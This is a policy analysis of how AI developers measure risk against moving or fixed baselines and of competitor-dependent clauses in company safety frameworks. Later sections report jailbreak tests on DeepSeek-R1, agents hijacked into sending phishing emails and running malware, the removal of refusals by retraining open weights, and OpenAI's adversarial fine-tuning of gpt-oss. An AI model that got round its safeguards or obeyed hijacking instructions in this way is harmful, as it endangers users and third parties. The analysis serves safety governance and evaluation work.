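All twenty releases comply with the rule. A developer that instead used a fixed baseline, and refused to release anything more than twice as risky as the starting model, would have stopped before the eighth release, which is 2.14 times as risky. The eighth looks no worse than the others when each is compared with the release before it.

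The 10 percent figure is arbitrary, since companies haven't said what increase they would accept. A stricter limit only delays the problem. At 5 percent, the risk doubles after fifteen releases instead of eight. Releases also come from the whole industry, so five developers releasing two models a year each would take ten steps a year, with each responsible for only two.

Because the rule sets the baseline at the riskiest model available, safer releases don't bring it back down. If nine developers are careful and a tenth releases a model as risky as the rule allows, the tenth developer's model sets the baseline. The baseline might fall if that developer withdrew its model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

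Even a rule that allowed no increase in risk could produce the same drift if developers underestimated the risk of their own models. Suppose the riskiest model on the market scores 100. A developer estimates that its new model also scores 100, but it actually scores 110. After the release, a competitor that judges other developers' models more accurately than its own takes 110 as the new baseline.

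How much the total harm grows depends on the type of risk. If attackers always choose the most dangerous model, harm from misuse depends roughly on the newest model and reaches 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases. Accidents add up across every model in use, so if the starting model and the ten after it all had the same number of users, accidents would be about 18.5 times what the starting model caused alone.

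*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. A percentage limit like the one above allows such growth. If the yearly chance of a serious attack starts at 2 percent, the first release adds 0.2 percentage points and the twentieth adds 1.2, bringing the total to about 13.5 percent. With a limit of 0.2 percentage points per release, the risk would grow more slowly and no longer exponentially, but twenty releases would still triple it to 6 percent.

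The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual accumulation "risk creep". Many models each add an increase too small to cross a threshold, and the increases compound. The warning carries some weight because the Forum's members are companies that use these comparisons. The Forum also notes that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. In the example, a single model three times as risky as the starting one would raise the baseline more than ten successive releases at the limit.

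Williams and colleagues compare the gradual version to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. They think this version is plausible, especially if no regulator or other body is monitoring total risk.

A moving baseline can still prevent risk from rising. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the requirement becomes stricter as transport becomes safer. GAMAB allows no increase in risk over good current practice, whereas an AI developer using a post-AI baseline compares its model with the most dangerous ones on the market.

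### The case against fixed baselines

The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed baseline could put a developer at a disadvantage if others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and that companies might be unable to sustain one without industry-wide or international standards. The Forum is an association of developers, so its members have a stake in this argument. Still, if customers left the developers that kept to a fixed baseline, the baseline would cover a shrinking share of the market.

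A more serious objection is that a fixed baseline can require safeguards that no longer prevent anything. A policy with a 2021 baseline would still require a filter in 2036, even if every attacker had long been able to get the help it blocks from an open-weight model.

Fixed baselines can also miss improvements in defence. The Forum points out that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. If software companies repair the flaws that attackers once exploited, a model with a given level of hacking ability will do less damage than it would have in 2021. If suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders more carefully, the same biological advice will help a novice less. A threshold based only on how much a model adds to the tools of 2021 doesn't account for either change. It could equally miss changes that increase risk, such as cheaper equipment that makes the same advice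 more useful to an attacker.

These objections are stronger against freezing the safeguards than against freezing the baseline. A developer could keep measuring risk against a 2021 baseline and still retire a useless filter, provided it explained why and reported how much total risk had risen.

Measuring risk against a fixed baseline gets harder as the baseline's date recedes. Researchers typically assess how much a model helps people by comparing it with what those people could learn from internet searches. But search engines now write answers with AI, and websites contain plenty of AI-generated text. Volunteers who use only the web in 2026 therefore already get some help from AI, so a study that treats them as the "no AI" group will probably underestimate how much difference AI has made since 2021.

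*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the baseline from historical evidence. It breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into parameters and estimates each one for a world without large language models, using the frequency of similar past events, case studies, incident reports, and specialist review. Researchers can then calculate how much risk the models add. The paper notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline, since there was no AI system to lose control of. For those scenarios, all of the risk has been added since the pre-AI world, so a developer can make the added risk look small only by comparing its system with other AI systems.

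Adding together the increases measured for each model against a fixed baseline can overstate the total increase. Suppose there were 10 successful attacks a year before AI, and the same attackers now carry out 30 a year using two equally capable, unfiltered models. With either model alone, they would still have carried out 30. Against the fixed baseline, each model adds 20 attacks, for a total of 40, which is twice the real increase. Against a moving baseline that includes the other model, each adds none. Getting the correct figure of 20 requires measuring the two models together.

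Alaga and Chen warn that under post-AI baselines, each model can appear to add little risk while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about what contributes to the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer could follow the first two recommendations by rewriting its reports, but the third is much harder because no developer controls the total.

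The Frontier Model Forum suggests instead that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would usefully prevent a company from undercutting its rivals, but it would not reverse a decline that had already happened, since the commitment would no longer require a filter once most of the industry had dropped it.

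### The baseline in California and EU law

Lawmakers have had to choose baselines too, though they don't use the term. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers, defines "catastrophic risk" to include the danger that a model will provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological or chemical weapon. The definition excludes information a model outputs if the public can already find it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model of the kind behind today's chatbots.

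Under this wording, information in a textbook or on a website can narrow what counts as a catastrophic risk, but output from a rival's chatbot can't. If ten competing models would all explain a dangerous step that nobody had published elsewhere, the exclusion still wouldn't cover the same explanation from an eleventh. This is close to a pre-AI baseline. The exemption for public information was a late addition, listed among the amendments in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

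However, the exclusion doesn't specify a date. Public sources grow, and people often post AI-generated answers online. If someone published a rival model's instructions on a website, a developer might argue that the information was now available from a source other than a foundation model. It is unclear from the wording whether that argument would hold. If it did, the baseline would still move, but more slowly.

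The exclusion is also narrow. It applies to information, so it offers little to a developer whose model carries out a cyberattack by itself. It helps define which risks the law covers but doesn't set how strong the safeguards against them must be. A developer could accept that its model posed a catastrophic risk under the law and still look at its rivals when choosing its protections. Companies may also define the term differently in their own policies. Anthropic uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk" in its Responsible Scaling Policy and deals with the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

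The European Union's wording is harder to interpret. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out commitments for developers who sign it. Commitment 5 covers safety measures, which reduce the harm a model might do, and Commitment 6 covers security measures, which protect the model from theft and unauthorised access.

According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 appears to allow a developer to compare its model with open ones. The reasoning is easiest to accept here, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. But the baseline moves, because each time someone releases a stronger open-weight model, more of the models it surpasses could qualify for weaker protection.

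Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may make the same comparison for safety. Under Commitment 5, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must ensure that the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. That phrase seems to refer to the model's own risk, regardless of what else is on the market. But Commitment 4 requires signatories to specify their criteria for acceptable risk, and a company might try to include a comparison with its competitors.

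Two other parts of the code make that harder to justify. Under its opening principles, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This is closer to GAMAB than to a post-AI baseline because it directs developers towards the best available practice. The code also relaxes some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can use this category to avoid independent external evaluation only if the comparison model has already been shown to comply with the code. An open-weight model could serve as the comparison, since outsiders can examine its architecture and test results, but a rival's model with no record of compliance could not.

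## Clauses in company safety frameworks that depend on competitors

Neither California's law nor the EU's code clearly prevents a developer from considering its rivals when it chooses its safeguards, and several developers have written competitor clauses into their safety frameworks. These clauses make a developer's safeguards depend on what other developers do. Some permit a company to lower its safeguards after a rival has acted less safely. Others let a company hold back a safeguard until the rest of the industry adopts it, and a few require a company to match stricter rivals.

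| Company | Date | Kind | What the clause allows or requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Lowering | May loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency | Replaced October 2024 |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Lowering | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Dropped February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Waiting | May adopt protocols only if others do | Removed September 2025 |
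| OpenAI | April 2025 | Lowering | May lower safeguards if a rival has a dangerous model without comparable ones | In the latest published version |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Waiting | Treats the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry | In force |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Matching | Must match stricter rivals in some situations | In force |

Companies can rewrite these clauses quickly. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so readers may get no advance notice.

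### Permission to lower safeguards

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In an extreme emergency, the policy let the company loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with government authorities. Anthropic's example was a case where a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI could help to stop it. A commercial rival that merely tested its models less carefully would have fallen far short of this standard.

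In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the exception with a much broader permission. It could lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic no longer needed an emergency or a conversation with a government, although it did promise to acknowledge the overall risk and to press for regulation. It could also have lowered its safeguards based on a forecast, before the rival's model existed, and the rival might then have missed the threshold or added protections before release.

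This permission was in tension with the policy's central pledge. In version 2.2, effective from May 2025, Anthropic still introduced the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the pledge was unconditional.

OpenAI's permission, in section 4.3 of its April 2025 framework, has more conditions. It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, provided that it:

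- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

OpenAI's announcement of the framework mentions only a rival that releases a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a rival that has developed one without releasing it. Attackers cannot use an unreleased model unless they steal it, so the framework's permission to lower a safeguard extends to cases where the argument for doing so is weak.

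The clause also covers the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI must normally halt development until it has specified adequate protections. Since the clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires, OpenAI could respond to a reckless rival by loosening the conditions for resuming development.

OpenAI makes all of these judgments itself. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework provides for outside tests of safeguards, but OpenAI decides whether a release warrants them. The clause has no end date and doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

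Section 4.2 gives competitors a less visible way to affect OpenAI's safeguards. It has the Safety Advisory Group consider rivals' deployments when reviewing a model's protections, without imposing the conditions in section 4.3. Read strictly, the two sections together require OpenAI to meet those conditions whenever a rival's conduct leads it to accept weaker protections. But the group could also leave the formal requirement unchanged, conclude that weaker protections satisfy it because of what rivals have already released, and recommend release without any public acknowledgement. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by adding a sentence that makes section 4.3 the only way to accept weaker protections because of a rival's conduct.

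OpenAI had a chance to add that sentence when it announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026. The company said it would change the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment. The announcement doesn't mention the competitor clause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, notes that most of the framework dates to December 2023, well before OpenAI added the clause.

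OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text and its clause probably still apply. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on complying with California and EU law, but described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had written in that framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update.

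Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, responded to the April 2025 framework by telling Fortune that the race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid such a race. Whether this works depends on the rival. Suppose a rival's safeguards block 60 of every 100 dangerous requests and OpenAI's block 98. OpenAI could go down to 61. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it would have to stay above OpenAI, so the decline would stop there. If the rival blocked nothing, OpenAI could go down to 1.

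### Applying OpenAI's conditions to an open-weight release

Hazel, another invented developer, publishes the weights of a model with High capability in biology. Hazel trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with modest skills can spend a day retraining a downloaded copy to answer them. OpenAI considers lowering the safeguards on its own model, which is also High in biology.

Because the weights are public, OpenAI can easily confirm the facts and even remove the refusals itself to see how long that takes.

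Public acknowledgement is also easy, since the clause specifies no form, date or level of detail. A paragraph in the documentation for OpenAI's next model would arguably be enough. OpenAI would still face questions from journalists, officials and its own staff, which might make it hesitate.

The requirement to be more protective than Hazel rules out very little. OpenAI's framework describes three arguments a developer might make about malicious users: that they can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them before they did unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Hazel can't make any of these arguments about downloaded copies. OpenAI could stop checking who its biology customers are, drop most of its monitoring, and keep a filter that stopped one dangerous request in ten, and it would still be more protective than Hazel and could easily share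 information to prove it.

The remaining test is on overall risk. High is a minimum level, so two models rated High can give an attacker quite different amounts of help. Suppose 50 people a year seriously attempt to produce a known pathogen. Each has a 3 percent chance of success with Hazel's model and would have a 5 percent chance with OpenAI's model if nothing stopped them.

| What OpenAI does | Attempts using Hazel's model | Attempts using OpenAI's model | Expected successes a year |
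|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its safeguards | 50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Weakens them, and 10 people get through | 40 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Removes them, and everyone switches | 0 | 50 | 2.5 |

If OpenAI weakened its safeguards as in the middle row, it would meet every other condition, but the expected number of successful attacks would rise by 13 percent, or one more every five years. Each attack might kill thousands of people. Most assessors would presumably call this a meaningful increase, although the framework gives no figure.

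The answer changes if OpenAI believes that its model would give attackers a 3.1 percent chance of success. Weakening the safeguards would then raise expected successes from 1.5 to 1.51, or one extra successful attack in a century. The decision depends on a small difference between two probabilities that nobody can measure directly, and the company that estimates this difference would save money by finding it to be small.

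One useful limit in the clause is that OpenAI may adjust safeguards only in the area of capability where the rival has been careless. Security for the model's weights protects against theft of both its hacking abilities and its knowledge of biology. If OpenAI's model were also High in cybersecurity, OpenAI could not use Hazel's biology model to justify guarding the weights less carefully.

### Safeguards that wait for the rest of the industry

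Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that some protections benefit society much less unless developers apply them broadly, and that the company's own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind could therefore have held back simply because its rivals had not adopted such protocols, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has done something dangerous. The framework also did not require Google DeepMind to confirm anything first, tell the public, or keep its safeguards ahead of its rivals'.

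If every developer had written the same condition, their policies would have allowed them all to adopt the protocols together or to wait for one another indefinitely.

Google DeepMind removed the condition in September 2025. The company still described certain protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It could no longer cite its own policy as permission to wait, but that reasoning would support restoring the condition.

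Other companies' frameworks take competitors into account without any such clause. In June 2025 Microsoft and Meta, and possibly Amazon, compared their own models with existing tools, including rivals' models. These comparisons can have the same effect as a clause that allows safeguards to be lowered, but without its conditions. Once a strong rival model is available, a company may find that its own next model no longer crosses the threshold for requiring safeguards. It then has no required safeguard to lower and no reduction to acknowledge. xAI's August 2025 framework, by contrast, included one limit that didn't depend on rivals, which required a deployed model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in the company's tests.

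### Anthropic's third version

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, a comprehensive rewrite that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic promises to advocate the industry-wide recommendations but doesn't commit to following them alone.

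Version 3.4 of the policy, effective from 8 July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page on 2 December 2026. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company's own plans are close to its industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters at least as strong as its original ones, access controls and payments to outsiders who find weaknesses. It expects to keep meeting the industry-wide standard but offers no guarantee against attackers who adapt.

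Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plans differ much more for models that could automate the work of top research teams. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a leading state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the argument also cover malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic's own plan is a list of projects: ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, better internal attempts to defeat its safeguards, and externally reviewed risk reports. It expects to lead the industry but says it can't unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced, so its policy depends on others for the most capable systems.

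If Hazel published its biology model while version 3.4 was in force, Anthropic's policy would not expressly permit the company to lower its protections in response. Anthropic's stated plan to maintain them doesn't depend on what rivals do. The text is firmer on this point than OpenAI's, and firmer than Anthropic's own policy was between October 2024 and February 2026.

Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead with a model when it considers the total risk from the industry's systems to be high. It must then explain in its Risk Report how its capabilities and protections compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that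 helps govern the company, must explicitly approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. OpenAI's framework has no comparable procedure for section 4.3. But OpenAI must find that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, whereas Anthropic's policy sets no limit on the increase as long as the company explains why the benefits justify it.

Other developers can also make lower security acceptable by accepting enforceable, industry-wide safety rules. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Two rivals bound by such a regime could therefore have somewhat weaker defences against each other and still follow the recommendation.

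### Duties to match stricter rivals

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains commitments that depend on competitors, most of which concern "highly capable" models. Under version 3.4, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. A model also qualifies if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress and further acceleration is likely. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

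| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Delay required? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
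| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

When Anthropic's lead obliges it to delay, the delay uses up that lead. If the company had a six-month lead and needed nine months to make its safety argument, the duty to delay would lapse at least three months before the work was finished.

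When competitors are close behind, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if all of them can make a strong safety argument. Suppose four competitors are about to develop highly capable models, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make that argument. The chance that all four can is only 41 percent. If one can't, Anthropic has no duty to delay, even if the other three protect their models much better than it does. It would only have to try to copy the individual safeguards it could afford.

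A close race with one careless competitor therefore falls outside both commitments that require a delay. A baseline reset is most likely in this situation, which is also where Anthropic thinks it would do the least good by stopping alone. The company acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know which situation applies and will have to use its best judgment.

Version 3.1, released in April 2026, made explicit that Anthropic remains free to take measures such as pausing development whenever it considers them appropriate, including outside these situations. Anthropic (2026) said this had already been true of version 3.0. The current text adds that the company would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic therefore hasn't ruled out a pause, but a company doesn't need a policy to have that freedom, and a rival deciding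 whether to restore a safeguard can't rely on Anthropic to use it.

Anthropic used the freedom within the year, pausing the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. He also describes halting AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable.

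Appendix A may already matter for other reasons. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If the company now has a highly capable model, it must assess how close its competitors are and how safe their systems are. The definition it would apply is recent, since Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research in April and again in July.

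### The dispute over Anthropic's change

Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. Its previous policy required protections that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The company argues that society's safety depends on the risk from all developers. In its view, if a careful developer paused to improve its protections while others continued without them, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

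OpenAI has since made a similar case for shared rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's argument that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

Anthropic's argument depends on the assumptions that the world is safer with the company at the frontier and that a pause would have little effect on the companies that carried on. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's responsible practices spread because job candidates who turn down other companies tell them why. If these effects are very strong, as Amodei says, dropping a well-known pledge could also lead rivals to adopt less responsible practices.

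Critics call the change a broken commitment. A promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, and the main thing that would make it hard is competitors racing ahead. Anthropic gave up the promise because of that competition. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that the change showed Anthropic moving into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could build gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

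Defenders can reply that Anthropic never promised to keep the policy unchanged and could always revise it. Even the first version had an exception for a reckless actor, and from October 2024 the policy openly allowed lower safeguards if a rival was dangerous enough. On this view, Anthropic merely admitted in version 3.0 that it wouldn't always stop alone.

The earlier permission supports the change less than it appears to. It was an exception that applied only if another developer posed a serious risk to the world, and otherwise the pledge to pause held. Anthropic didn't claim that this condition had been met. In its July 2026 text, it says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others press on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic removed the commitment because it thought that situation was likely. The change therefore wasn't a baseline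 reset as defined here, because a reset requires a rival to have loosened something first.

The timing gave critics another reason for suspicion. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. The commitments attached to that threshold were therefore about to become more demanding in practice. Anthropic could reasonably say that this was why it needed a policy it could follow, and the dates alone don't establish its motive.

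The rewrite also added obligations that don't depend on competitors. Anthropic must publish regular Risk Reports, maintain a roadmap of safety goals and report when it fails to meet them, and in some circumstances submit its reasoning to outside reviewers who may publish their disagreements. These obligations make it easier to find out what Anthropic is doing, but don't require it to stop any of it.

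GovAI gave the new version a mixed assessment and noted that company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If lawmakers keep borrowing from these frameworks, a commitment that a leading company drops from its policy may also become harder to put into law.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that, by the time of the November pause, Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. According to Techkoll, Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute had condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

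### Whether anyone has used a lowering clause

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a clause that permits lower safeguards. In the best-known decisions of 2026, developers chose more caution. Before Anthropic's pause in November, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer and put its largest planned run on hold while it strengthened its protections.

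OpenAI hasn't announced any use of section 4.3, which is fairly good evidence that it hasn't used the clause, because doing so requires a public acknowledgement. This is much weaker evidence that rivals haven't influenced OpenAI's safeguards, since the Safety Advisory Group can consider other developers' deployments under section 4.2 without announcing anything. A company whose thresholds compare its models with existing tools could also have required less protection without describing this as a change.

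If Anthropic relied on marginal risk, it would have to disclose this in its Risk Reports. The core argument on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. Both claims are about Anthropic's own models, and their truth does not depend on whether competitors keep their safeguards.

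## DeepSeek-R1 and the effect of open-weight releases

A company can most easily use a lowering clause when a rival releases open weights, because it can test the rival's model itself. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known test case. Within seven months of R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI had promised to bring some releases forward, had reportedly shortened its safety testing, and had published open weights of its own. It is unclear which of these steps R1 caused.

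### Why the effect lasts

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model or keep others from retraining it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that the developer also can no longer improve the model's safeguards as weaknesses emerge or control who has access.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which stops most people from removing the safeguards themselves. But one professional team can remove them and publish the result for everyone else. Perplexity, an American search company, did something similar with R1 in early 2025 by publishing a version retrained to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors. Someone with a worse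 purpose could have removed other refusals.

The permanence of an open release also affects the companies that respond to it. A company that drops a filter because a hosted rival has none can show good faith by restoring it when the rival adds one. An open-weight rival can't add a filter to copies people have already downloaded, so the company never gets that occasion to restore its own, and any developer can keep saying the capability is already available as long as copies exist.

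An old open model loses importance as closed models improve, because a developer can't use it to excuse weak safeguards on a far more capable model. The effect of an open release therefore depends on how close it comes to the best closed models and how much it would help an attacker.

### What DeepSeek released

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, it scored 79.8 percent on problems from an American mathematics competition, just above OpenAI's o1 at 79.2 percent, and 71.5 percent on graduate-level science questions, below o1's 75.7 percent.

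Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the closed models at launch. This is the time between the release of R1's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on the same index, which was OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. By the same measure, R1 wasn't unusually close, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind in July 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, however, finds the smallest gap around the time of R1, so whether R1 was unusually close seems to depend on the choice of tests. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects attributes R1's closeness to DeepSeek's switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies did.

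On 31 January 2025, soon after R1's release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that they had tested it with 50 harmful requests from a standard test set, using an automated method to get round its refusals. R1 blocked none of them. The same method succeeded 26 percent of the time against o1-preview, but 96 percent against Llama 3.1 405B.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, released a larger evaluation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common technique for getting round refusals, compared with 8 percent for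 the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with software tools. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

CAISI did this work under a White House plan for evaluating Chinese AI, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance, so the framing calls for some caution. But the result on refusals fits the earlier test. It applies to the models as DeepSeek published them, and an attacker who retrains a downloaded copy can remove the refusals even from an open model that reliably refuses harmful requests.

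The Llama result shows that R1 wasn't the first capable open model with weak safeguards. R1 stood out because a little-known company had nearly matched OpenAI's reasoning models at a low price. R1 was probably not dangerous enough to support the argument for weaker safeguards. OpenAI judged o3, a stronger model released in April 2025, to be below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. If R1 was also below that threshold, a developer couldn't cite it as a reason to drop the safeguards that High capability requires.

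### What OpenAI did next

On 27 January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive in a post on X, welcomed the new competitor, and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Altman thus named the rival and its effect on OpenAI's plans, but he was reacting to R1's quality and price, and he mentioned no safeguards at either company. This was commercial pressure of the kind Airbus put on Boeing. It is also uncertain whether R1 affected the timing of OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, which was released on 31 January, because Altman had announced on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks.

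The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. The newspaper linked the cut to pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

Only the timing question, out of the four for recognising a reset, clearly favours R1 as the cause. The newspaper's report concerned competition in general, and OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek had published very little about its own safety testing before release, so OpenAI had no shorter testing period to copy. Automation is a plausible alternative explanation, as it was for the invented developer Birch. Competition probably reduced the time OpenAI's testers had, but no public evidence links the reduction to R1 in particular.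 The competitor clause that OpenAI published a few days after the report does not name DeepSeek either.

The case that R1 influenced OpenAI is stronger for open weights. In a public question-and-answer session on 31 January, someone asked Altman whether OpenAI would publish model weights. He said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, though not all his colleagues agreed and it wasn't the highest priority. OpenAI had last published the weights of a large language model in 2019. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

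OpenAI's move toward open weights came soon after R1 and was the same kind of change DeepSeek had made. But Altman didn't give R1 as the reason in his answer, and OpenAI had other reasons. Meta had been winning over developers with open models since 2023, and some businesses want a model they can run on their own machines. R1 probably made the decision easier or brought it forward. It doesn't seem to have made OpenAI careless about the release. Altman postponed it in July for more safety tests because weights can't be recalled once they are public.

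### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous malicious users could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) points out that developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a model that attackers can retrain.

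They therefore played the attacker themselves. They assumed an adversary with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first retrained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist material and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking puzzles.

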